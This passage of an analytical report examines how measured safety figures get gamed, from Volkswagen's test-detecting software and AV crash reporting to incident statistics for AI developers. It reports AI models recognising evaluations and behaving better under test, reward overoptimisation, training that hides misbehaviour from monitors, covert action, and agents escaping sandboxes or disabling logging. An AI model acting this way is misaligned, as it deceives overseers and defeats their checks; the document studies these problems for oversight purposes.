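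The standard applied to every carmaker, so Reynaert and Sallee could not compare regulated carmakers with unregulated ones, and their case that the policy caused the gaming rests mainly on timing. But they ruled out several other explanations. When they controlled for car model, season and distance driven, the gap still grew by about 41 percentage points, or about 34 when they also controlled for the car's age. The gap grew at all ten brands with the most data, so a change in one company's drivers or technology is unlikely to be the cause.

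*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) found the same rise in a wider survey, which combined 15 sources on 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. The gap grew from 8 per cent in 2001 to 39 per cent in 2017. It tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which is when engineers have the most freedom to fit a car to the test. The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers were under less pressure by then, because they had met that year's target two years early and had until 2020 to meet the next one. The paper also suggests that they may have run out of ways to exploit the test, or that public scrutiny may have begun to deter them.

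The EU began to replace the test in 2017 and has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used the meters' data from about 8 million cars. The gap for combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, was 18 per cent for those registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for those from 2023. For plug-in hybrids it grew from 265 to 401 per cent, mainly because the test assumes far more electric driving than drivers do.

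The same data also show a real improvement. Average official emissions of new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, and Díaz and colleagues estimate that road emissions fell by 15 per cent. Almost all of the fall on the road came from the growing share of battery-electric cars. Among cars with exhaust emissions, the official average fell by 16 per cent and the road average by 1 per cent. The official figure therefore combined a real cut in emissions with better test results, and only a second source of data could separate the two.

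### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen equipped diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full emission controls only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three criminal charges.

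*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains how Volkswagen's software could recognize an emissions test. Regulators publish the exact conditions of a test so that every laboratory can repeat it fairly. One US test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at set speeds. The software compared the time and distance driven with those of a standard test and relaxed some emissions controls when they did not match. According to IBTimes UK's *VW emissions cheat 'smoking gun' discovered by computer researchers*, it also checked the position of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn when the car is on rollers.

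Running the full emissions controls all the time was costly. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which the New York Attorney General alleged that Volkswagen's soot filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, while the required standard was 120,000. They searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential cheating device in 406. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in a Fiat model, and strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code for both companies.

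An emissions test measures only what comes out of the tailpipe, so regulators could hardly have found the defeat device by repeating the test more carefully. Contag and colleagues found it because someone had written the condition into code that other people could read. A neural network has no such line of code to find, since its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

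Many US sites that measure particulate pollution run only one day in six, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. The federal regulator publishes each year's schedule in advance. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter permits for their factories and can lose federal highway money, so local officials have a reason to care about the readings.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days at sites that were monitored one day in six. Particulate pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The difference exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit and almost vanished when its air had been good. It did not appear at sites monitored daily, and at the one-in-six-day sites it disappeared after the monitor was retired. The comparison is unusually convincing because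 no natural cycle in weather or traffic repeats every six days.

The effect on a county's record is modest. If ground-level pollution changed by the same percentages as the satellite readings, measurements from monitored days would understate a site's average by about 1.3 per cent in general and by about 6 per cent in periods near the limit. An error of this size matters only for counties close to breaking the rule, which are the ones the rule is meant to identify.

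The air really was cleaner on monitored days. On days when the monitors ran, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less. The satellite data can't identify which factories or drivers cut back, and Zou does not claim that they all acted together. His evidence suggests that polluters cut emissions for a day without making up for it later, so the monitoring did some good even though it made the air on other days look cleaner than it was.

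### Training too hard on a learned score

AI developers tune systems to measures as part of ordinary training. Many train a reward model on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer, then use it to score new answers automatically. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising heavily for such a score. Human grading would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people's true preferences and trained smaller proxy models on labels it generated. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the large reward model.

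As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. When the language model simply produced many answers and the proxy picked the best, this curve fitted the results well:

R(d) = d × (α − βd).

R is the gain in the true score, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from those the model would normally give. α describes how useful the proxy is at the start, and β how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With n answers to choose from, d² equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so R can be written in terms of n. The table does this for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

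| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six, although the result's proxy score is much higher. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a curve with a different shape, but it also rose and then fell. The peaks were higher with larger proxy models. The experiment used models from 2022 and an artificial standard of truth, so the curve's general shape is a safer guide to current systems than its constants.

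In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found a similar decline in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, often before training had completed one pass through the data. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models and used their more cautious estimates, which almost eliminated the decline when the system picked the best of many answers. Developers can therefore limit overoptimisation if they look for it.

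Safety signals are open to the same problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training against a monitor's signal can remove the signal while the behaviour continues. This matters for incident reports because reports in the state laws' deception category depend on somebody noticing the deception. After such training, a developer could see fewer alerts, file fewer reports in good faith and wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour had improved.

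### Models that recognise a test

A developer's safety tests also lose value if a model can tell them from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets that covered both tests and real use. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a simple human baseline reached 92 per cent. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents' tasks than on chats.

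That study asked models to classify transcripts, so it doesn't show whether they mention unprompted that they might be in a test. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model did so in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal patterns they associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Good results in the ordinary audit therefore depended partly on the model treating it as a test.

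In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, trained models to apply written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction. In their tests, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also more often mentioned being tested, and further experiments showed that a model acted covertly less often when its reasoning mentioned a test than when it did not. The fall may be partly a real improvement and partly a result of models recognising tests, but the researchers could not say how much each contributed.

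Newer models were harder to evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In the same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded that an early version had remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo Research did not expect its tests to provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further work. Counting such remarks gives only a rough measure of the problem, since a model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so and behave no differently.

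Models also mistake real environments for simulations, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the internet when it published a malicious package during an Anthropic test. If a model behaves worse when it believes the consequences aren't real, it is dangerous whenever that belief is wrong.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares AI evaluation with the Volkswagen case and argues that the risk goes deeper, because a model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to. That is fair, but the essay goes too far in describing models as learning from an evaluation while it is under way. A test normally leaves a model's weights unchanged. Models adapt when developers train them on tasks that resemble the tests or choose between versions by their scores. Developers can therefore interrupt the process. Anthropic, for example, reported removing some material that resembled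 its alignment tests from the training data for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Pressure that produces real repairs

Pressure on a measure does not always spoil the product. The European figures include the growing sales of electric cars, and Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about a third of the early gains in fuel economy were real. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of air pollution monitors in China, found that the monitors led officials to act against local firms more often, helped them choose better which firms to act against, and reduced total pollution. The monitors measured pollution in real time, so firms could not wait for a day without measurement, as they could around many US sites. The two countries differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that lasting improvements are more likely when temporary ones are hard to arrange.

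A company will probably improve its reported figure in whichever way is easiest. If an agent escapes its test environment through one faulty service, repairing the service is easy and also improves the record. Anthropic made this kind of repair when it banned internet access in its internal evaluations. Removing a tendency to deceive is much harder, because nobody can reliably confirm that it is gone, but reducing the number of alerts is easy and looks like progress. The same reporting duty could therefore improve containment while making the evidence about deception worse.

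Users may not notice the gap between reported and actual performance. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers gained on balance from the gaming even when it fooled them, because carmakers saved money and charged less, though the extra emissions harmed everyone. Customers of an AI company may be just as content with a capable, cheap model whose safety figures are overstated, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the figures are right.

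### Whether a reporting law has had this effect

The experiments show that safety signals can degrade when developers optimise against them, and evaluators have found that models' ability to recognise tests already complicates safety testing. No public evidence shows that a reporting law has caused a developer to train a model to reduce its reportable events, and there are reasons to doubt that one has. Critical safety incidents are too rare to train on directly, and most of the experiments predate California's reporting duty. Competition for high benchmark scores also gives developers a stronger reason to tune models to tests than sending a short form to a state office does.

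Tuning to the reported measure is more likely to happen indirectly. Under a reporting duty, an alert about an agent may start an investigation and a filing deadline, so alerts create more work. A manager who wants fewer alerts may ask for training that reduces their number, and everyone involved may regard this as safety work.

Training records could show whether a reporting duty led a developer to use its alerts as a training signal, if they recorded when and why the team began doing so. A change made soon after the duty took effect, with the number of reports given as a reason, would be strong evidence. Without such records, researchers would need a second measure of the same behaviour that no developer had trained on, as fuel receipts provided for cars' fuel use. If a company's own alerts fell after the duty began while the independent measure stayed level, and models outside the duty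 showed no such gap, the law would be a likely cause. However, a growing ability to recognise tests could produce the same gap. Comparison with models outside the duty may not rule this out, because models above California's computing threshold are usually also more capable.

Researchers who study cars had years of fuel data from before the policy, but almost nobody collected equivalent data on AI models before the first reporting duties began. An independent evaluator could still run the same unpublished tests on model versions from before and after each duty began, if the companies had kept them and allowed access.

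## What mandated reports have done to safety data on automated driving

Companies that build self-driving cars have had to report safety events for longer than any other AI developers. California began requiring them to report collisions in 2014, and soon also required yearly counts of how often the automation disengaged or a driver took over. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has collected crash reports nationwide. Outsiders can compare parts of this record with police files and insurance claims, so it is a better test of how mandatory reporting affects safety data than anything yet available from AI laboratories.

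### California's disengagement reports

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to test automated cars on public roads. Its former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company reported yearly how many miles each car had driven every month and, for its disengagements, the type of road, the cause, and who or what initiated them.

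The software logs the failures it detects, but whether safety required the driver to step in is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and companies made it in different ways. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, simulated what the car would have done without the intervention and left out the cases in which nothing bad would have happened. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, by the engineer Brad Templeton, calls this probably the right approach. Safety drivers should take over whenever they have doubts, and a government report shouldn't make them hesitate. But the count then depends on the company's own simulator, and Templeton notes that only Waymo had given details of its method.

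Apple's 2018 filing shows how much the figures depended on a company's interpretation of the reporting rule. Its cars averaged 1.1 miles between disengagements over the year. Apple explained that in July it had begun to report only "important" disengagements, and it counted 28 of these in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The cars may also have improved, but not by enough to explain a difference this large.

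Researchers who used the reports had little information to correct them with. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* notes that the DMV set no categories for the causes of disengagements, so each study made up its own. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some manufacturers left out driver takeovers they considered unnecessary, and nobody could identify the underlying cause of a failure without access to the company's logs.

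### Miles, roads and rankings

Journalists and campaigners usually compared miles per disengagement. The table gives this figure for several companies, as reported by Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) and The Robot Report (2021).

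| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5,600 | 11,000 | 13,219 | 29,945 |
| Cruise (General Motors) | | 5,205 | 12,221 | 28,520 |
| AutoX | | | | 20,367 |
| Zoox | | | | 1,627 |
| Aurora | | | | 329 |

The Robot Report described Waymo and Cruise as the leaders for 2020 and AutoX as a distant third. Waymo's average miles per disengagement came from about 21 disengagements and Cruise's from about 27. If disengagements occur at random at a steady rate, Waymo's count is consistent with a true average of 20,000 to 48,000 miles and Cruise's with 20,000 to 43,000, so the data cannot show which company had the higher true average. AutoX had only two disengagements in about 41,000 miles, and a third would have cut its average to under 14,000.

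Companies also reported the type of road for disengagements but not for miles, so nobody could work out separate rates for freeways and city streets. Suppose a car disengages once every 20,000 miles on freeways and once every 2,000 miles on city streets. If it drives 100,000 miles, half on each, it will have 27.5 disengagements, or about one every 3,600 miles. If nine-tenths of the miles are on freeways, it will have 9.5, or about one every 10,500 miles. The same car could therefore rank higher just because it drove more on freeways.

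In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, said that to look good in the state's reports, he would drive a lot of easy freeway miles in California and do his real testing elsewhere. He said he would also look good if he registered and never tested at all. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt said the disengagement measure was already causing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. He added that drivers sometimes disengaged out of courtesy to other road users.

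Neither of them documented a particular company's move to easier roads, and Cruise did the opposite. In AECCafe's *Latest California Autonomous Vehicle "Disengagement Reports" Show Robot Cars Not Safe* (2018), Cruise explained that it tested among San Francisco's traffic, pedestrians and cyclists because "by doing so we get better faster". Its miles per disengagement still rose steeply, from 7,635 in the first half of 2019, when it reported 43 disengagements, to 20,110 in the second half, when it reported 25. Cruise attributed the change to upgrades and to revised testing procedures. The upgrades made the cars better, but the procedures may only have changed when drivers took over, and readers can't separate the two effects using the public figures.

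In February 2020, Waymo and Cruise led a backlash against California's self-driving data requirement, according to *Waymo joins backlash against California self-driving data requirement* (Lienert and Vengattil, 2020). Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes Waymo's objection that the measure did not distinguish its performance from that of others. The criticism is more credible because the two companies had the best figures, but they also had their own reasons to want less disclosure. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reports that San Francisco officials criticised both for trying to keep basic operational data confidential.

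### What California collects now

The meaning of a disengagement changed again once cars drove with no one inside. Templeton explains in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that, with no driver to take over, a disengagement could only be a remote order to stop or a software failure. Cruise reported none in 6,400 driverless miles for 2021, but this can't be compared with its earlier figures. The reports also covered only testing, not commercial service. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *AB3061*, would have extended them to deployed vehicles, but it did not become law.

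On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that abolished disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had collectively opposed expanding them, arguing that many disengagements were routine or discretionary.

Companies now file monthly reports instead. For cars with a test driver, they report takeovers caused by a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automation from driving reliably. For driverless cars, they report cases where a vehicle becomes immobilised. They also report hard braking and miles driven, and they must file even in a month without a system failure.

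Companies still have to interpret some of these terms. If a car with no fault in its sensors or software misjudges a gap and the driver grabs the wheel, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Under the old definition, the same event would have counted if the driver had to act for safety.

The threshold for hard braking leaves less to interpretation. A company must report an event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher, which excludes most streets in San Francisco. The DMV raised the threshold because counting harmless manoeuvres could mislead the public. It also dropped a requirement to explain every braking event, because companies would have had to review each one by hand. A company could still lower its count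 by tuning its software to brake more gently, which would be dangerous when a car needed to stop hard.

### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of crashes rather than disengagements. According to Ballard Spahr (2023), the agency's sources of timely crash notifications were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers before it issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human supervises, and automated driving systems such as Waymo's, which do all of the driving, at least in some conditions.

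NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash within five days if it kills anyone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle has to be towed away. Companies must report many of these systems' less serious crashes monthly. A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for instance if its sudden braking allegedly causes another car to hit a wall.

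The deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which the order defines as information from any source in any form, including press reports and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. An email from an injured cyclist counts as notice even if nobody at the company has looked at the car's logs yet. Under California's AI law, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

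NHTSA has amended the order three times. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) describes the original order and the amendment made within weeks of it. Mayer Brown (2025) and FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) describe the latest amendment.

| Version | Main change | Likely effect on the number of reports |
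|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | NHTSA orders 108 companies to report, within a day for serious crashes | Creates the record |
| August 2021 | Companies file through a web portal | None, since the criteria stayed the same |
| May 2023 | NHTSA adopts some changes the industry wanted and writes existing practice into the order | Probably small |
| June 2025 | Five days replace one; some minor crashes and duplicate reports drop out | A fall |

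The 2025 amendment reduces the number of reports in several ways. A crash involving a driver-assistance system no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed. Companies can also omit crashes that cause $1,000 or less in damage, unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. This mainly removes minor crashes in which another driver hit the automated car, so crashes that the automated car caused should make up a larger share of the remaining reports. When a crash involves several companies, only one now has to report it, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA had warned that the totals in some of its charts could exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies reported the same one.

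Report counts can't show how large each effect was, because companies also put more cars on the road over the same years. Anyone who compares reports from before and after June 2025 without allowing for the new rules could mistake a change in reporting for safer driving. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) objected that the amendment dropped some useful reports and did not meaningfully address underreporting by companies.

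### Why the order counts the last 30 seconds

A driver-assistance system often switches off before an impact. The driver may brake, or the software may reach its limits and hand back control. If a company had to report only crashes in which the system was running at impact, it could leave out many crashes the system had led to. It could even design the software to switch off when a collision became unavoidable.

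The order counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so switching it off at the last moment doesn't lower the count. A car going 60 miles per hour travels half a mile in 30 seconds, and no system could predict most crashes from that far away. The definition also covers an attempt to switch the system on during those 30 seconds, even if the car rejected it.

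In 2022, as part of its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. It found that on average Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact, so a rule that counted only crashes with Autopilot engaged at impact would have missed many of them. This doesn't prove that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid blame, since a system that detects an imminent crash has good reason to hand over or brake. Tesla's own safety statistics also count crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact.

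Because of the 30-second window, the reports also include some crashes unrelated to the system. A driver may switch off the automation, drive for 25 seconds and then crash while running a red light. NHTSA can accept these extra reports because it uses the reports to find crashes worth investigating, but a researcher who treated every report as a failure of automation would overstate the danger.

### What Cruise left out

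On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day follow-up. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to show officials the full video, but connection problems sometimes interrupted it, and staff did not mention the dragging themselves. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing misrepresented safety information among its reasons.

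Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission in 2024. It also paid $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than these penalties, because it stopped the company's driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

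Cruise noticed the event, classified it correctly and filed a report, so a count of its reports would have been accurate. But it withheld what mattered most for judging the software, which was that the car had failed to detect a person underneath it and had started moving again. An official using the report to find design faults would have examined the collision, which a human driver had started, and missed the manoeuvre that followed.

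### Crashes that reach a company late or never

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The order had required companies to report within one or five days of learning of a crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Under the 2025 amendment, NHTSA can still penalise companies for filing late under earlier versions of the order.

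The more basic problem is that manufacturers learn of very different shares of their crashes. NHTSA's first release of data on driver-assistance systems, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90. Tesla had many cars with these systems on the road, but it also received crash data from its cars over the air, while other manufacturers often relied on customer complaints. NHTSA cautioned against using the figures to compare manufacturers. A company with poor data links could appear safer than Tesla because it heard of fewer of its crashes.

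Tesla's own crash count was also incomplete. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it noted that Tesla received automatic data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deployed in about 18 per cent of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. Tesla could therefore have detected a larger share of its crashes than any other manufacturer and still have missed most of the less severe ones.

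### Insurance claims and police-reported crashes

Researchers avoided some of these problems by using records that the companies did not create. People file insurance claims to get compensation for crash damage, so the number of claims doesn't depend on how a manufacturer interprets a reporting rule.

*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2023) used claims data from the insurer Swiss Re. In 3.8 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers in comparable areas. They had no bodily injury claims, while the human rate was 1.11 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had only about four injury claims over the same distance, so zero was encouraging, but chance could have played a considerable part.

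The same group then analysed 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024). The human baseline came from about 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo had 9 property damage claims, compared with about 78 expected for human drivers, and 2 bodily injury claims, compared with about 26. Even if Waymo was lucky and its usual rate would produce seven injury claims over that distance, that rate would still be far lower than the human one.

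Comparisons using police-reported crashes require more adjustment. Owners of automated cars must report minor scrapes, but NHTSA estimates that police never hear about some 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property, or about 32 per cent of crashes that injure someone, so a direct comparison would make human drivers look safer than they are. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024), Kusano and colleagues counted only Waymo crashes that were also reported to police. They found about 2.1 per million miles, against about 4.7 for human drivers, a reduction of roughly 55 per cent. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction was about 80 per cent after they adjusted the human figure for unreported cases.

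Waymo employees co-wrote all three studies, and Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the insurance comparisons. The insurance studies are stronger evidence of safety because claimants have no reason to protect Waymo, but they cover only crashes for which someone could hold the car's owner liable. The police comparison covers crashes regardless of fault, but its Waymo data come from the company's mandated reports, so it would miss any crash Waymo left out. Both methods show Waymo doing better, and they have different weaknesses, so its lower crash rate is unlikely to be an artefact of its reporting.

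These results apply to Waymo in the areas where it operated and provide little evidence about other companies. All three studies also needed data on miles driven, which the federal order does not require companies to report. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, NHTSA has said it may propose requiring companies to report mileage and the number of vehicles in service.

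### What carries over to AI developers

Frontier AI developers could repeat several of these failures. Their staff also have to judge whether an intervention was necessary. If an engineer stops an agent that is about to change its own permissions, nobody knows what it would have done next. A duty to report every such stop could make engineers slower to intervene, as Templeton feared with safety drivers, while a duty to report only the necessary ones would leave the company to decide which those were. Developers could also file on time but leave out the worst part of an event, as Cruise did. The AI laws of California and New York make this easy because they require only a short description.

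The reasoning behind the 30-second window also applies to AI agents. An agent can start a process that does harm after its own session has ended, just as a car can crash after its automation has switched off. A company that counted only what happened while the agent was running would miss this harm.

The methods that exposed weak data on automated cars work less well for AI agents. A crash usually leaves a damaged car, and often a police report or an injured person with a lawyer, but an insurer or police officer would have nothing to record if an agent faked its logs inside a company's own network.

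AI developers also have no agreed equivalent of miles driven. They could count test runs or hours of agent activity. In Anthropic's July review, for example, about one test run in 23,500 led to a break-in. That rate is more useful than a bare count, but a run can be a two-minute lookup or a day of hacking. A developer could therefore lower its rate by adding easy runs, as a car company could by adding freeway miles. There is no human baseline either. Insurers know how often people crash, but nobody has measured how often human engineers exceed their permissions when given the same tasks as an AI agent.

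## What altered records can and cannot prove about safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that wants to let a coding agent work unsupervised might claim that the agent almost never oversteps its permissions, and cite a year of incident records as evidence. The claim covers all such incidents, but the records include only those that got through every step of the reporting chain.

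An incomplete record can still refute a safety claim. One well-documented break-in disproves the claim that an agent stays inside its test environment, even if others went unnoticed. An incomplete record can also show how a failure happened, as Anthropic's transcript did for the model that reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The same record gives much weaker support to the claim that failures are rare, because the developer must also show that it would have noticed and recorded them.

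### A safer developer with more reports

Two developers could both keep honest records for a year but differ in how closely they monitor their agents and how broadly they read the legal definition.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 40 |
| Noticed | 20 (20%) | 32 (80%) |
| Classified as reportable | 10 (50% of those) | 24 (75% of those) |
| Filed | 10 | 24 |
| Share of events that end in a report | 10% | 60% |

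Company B has fewer than half as many events as Company A but files more than twice as many reports. An official who ranks the two by number of reports gets the order wrong, although neither company has lied. If each cites its report count in a safety case, A understates its events by a factor of ten and B by a factor of less than two.

Dividing each company's reports by the share of its events that get reported gives the true number of events, which is 100 for A (10 / 0.1) and 40 for B (24 / 0.6). Officials rarely know these shares, but they can rank the two companies without exact values. B files 2.4 times as many reports as A, so B has fewer events if its share is more than 2.4 times A's. If inspectors found monitors on most of B's agents but only a fifth of A's, that would probably be enough to show that B has fewer events.

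Even correct counts have to be read alongside the hours worked. If A's agents worked 200,000 hours and B's worked 40,000, A had one event every 2,000 hours and B had one every 1,000. A hospital choosing between the two agents should care about that rate, which favours A. An official worried about the total harm in a year should worry more about A, which had more events. A safety case for a stated use has to use the rate, and the hours should come from similar work, since easy tasks would lower the rate as freeway miles did for cars.

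### What an absence of reports means

Suppose events happen independently at an average of λ a year, and a share r of them ends in a report. The chance of a year with no reports is then

P(0) = e^(−λr).

If a developer has ten expected events and its reporting chain passes on 5 per cent of them, the probability that no reports arrive is 0.61. If the chain passes on 80 per cent, the probability is 0.0003. The table compares this developer with a safer one that has one expected event.

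| Share of events that end in a report | Chance of no reports, 10 events expected | Chance of no reports, 1 event expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.0003 | 0.45 | About 1,300 |

The ratio measures how strongly an empty record favours the safer developer. Take an official who initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind. If the record is empty after a year, the official should put the chance that the company is the safer kind at 61 per cent with a 5 per cent chain and 99.9 per cent with an 80 per cent chain.

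An empty record also sets an upper limit on the number of events. If a developer averaged more than three reports a year, the chance of a year with none would be less than 5 per cent, so statisticians often treat three as the limit. Dividing three by the share of events that end in a report gives a limit of about 60 events if that share is 5 per cent and about 4 if it is 80 per cent.

These figures assume that events are independent, but AI failures may come in bursts because one flaw can let many agents escape in the same week. If the ten expected events come in a single burst that happens once a year on average, even a developer that notices everything has a 0.37 chance of seeing no events in a given year. A year with no events is then much weaker evidence than the table suggests.

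The legal threshold also limits what the records can show, because incidents serious enough to meet it may be rare. A developer that averages one critical safety incident every ten years will have none to report in about 90 per cent of years. So if California's first published summary contains no critical safety incidents, readers will learn little from it about how well developers control their agents.

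### What a rising count means

Suppose developer A installs better monitoring, which raises its detection rate from 20 to 60 per cent, and uses what it learns to cut events from 100 to 60. If it still judges half of the detected events to be reportable, it files 60 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18 reports, up from 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. Its reports have risen by 80 per cent while its events have fallen by 40 per cent. A company that dismissed half of its monitoring staff could file fewer reports while more events occurred.

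A count can also rise because of how a company groups events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and find no agreed answer. The hypothetical agent that switched off its logging tool four times in a month could add either one incident or four to the record.

Dates can help separate these explanations. If better detection caused a rise, many of the new reports should concern old events, as in Anthropic's search of its past tests, and the delay between event and discovery should shrink afterward. Reports of minor events should also increase more than reports of serious ones, because a company probably noticed most of the serious ones already. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates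 but does not formally define them. California requires only the date of the incident, so its officials can't calculate the delay from the required items.

It also helps to know who found each event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. These were ordinary service failures, which customers tend to notice. Users are less likely to notice an agent that evades monitoring inside a company, so a record that relies on people's reports will probably miss a larger share of such events.

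### Minor injuries and deaths in coal mines

Some events are harder to leave out of a record than others. A miner with a sore back may keep working, and the injury may never reach the mine's log, but a mine can hardly conceal a death. If one group of mines records more minor injuries but fewer deaths than another, the second group may be recording a smaller share of its minor injuries.

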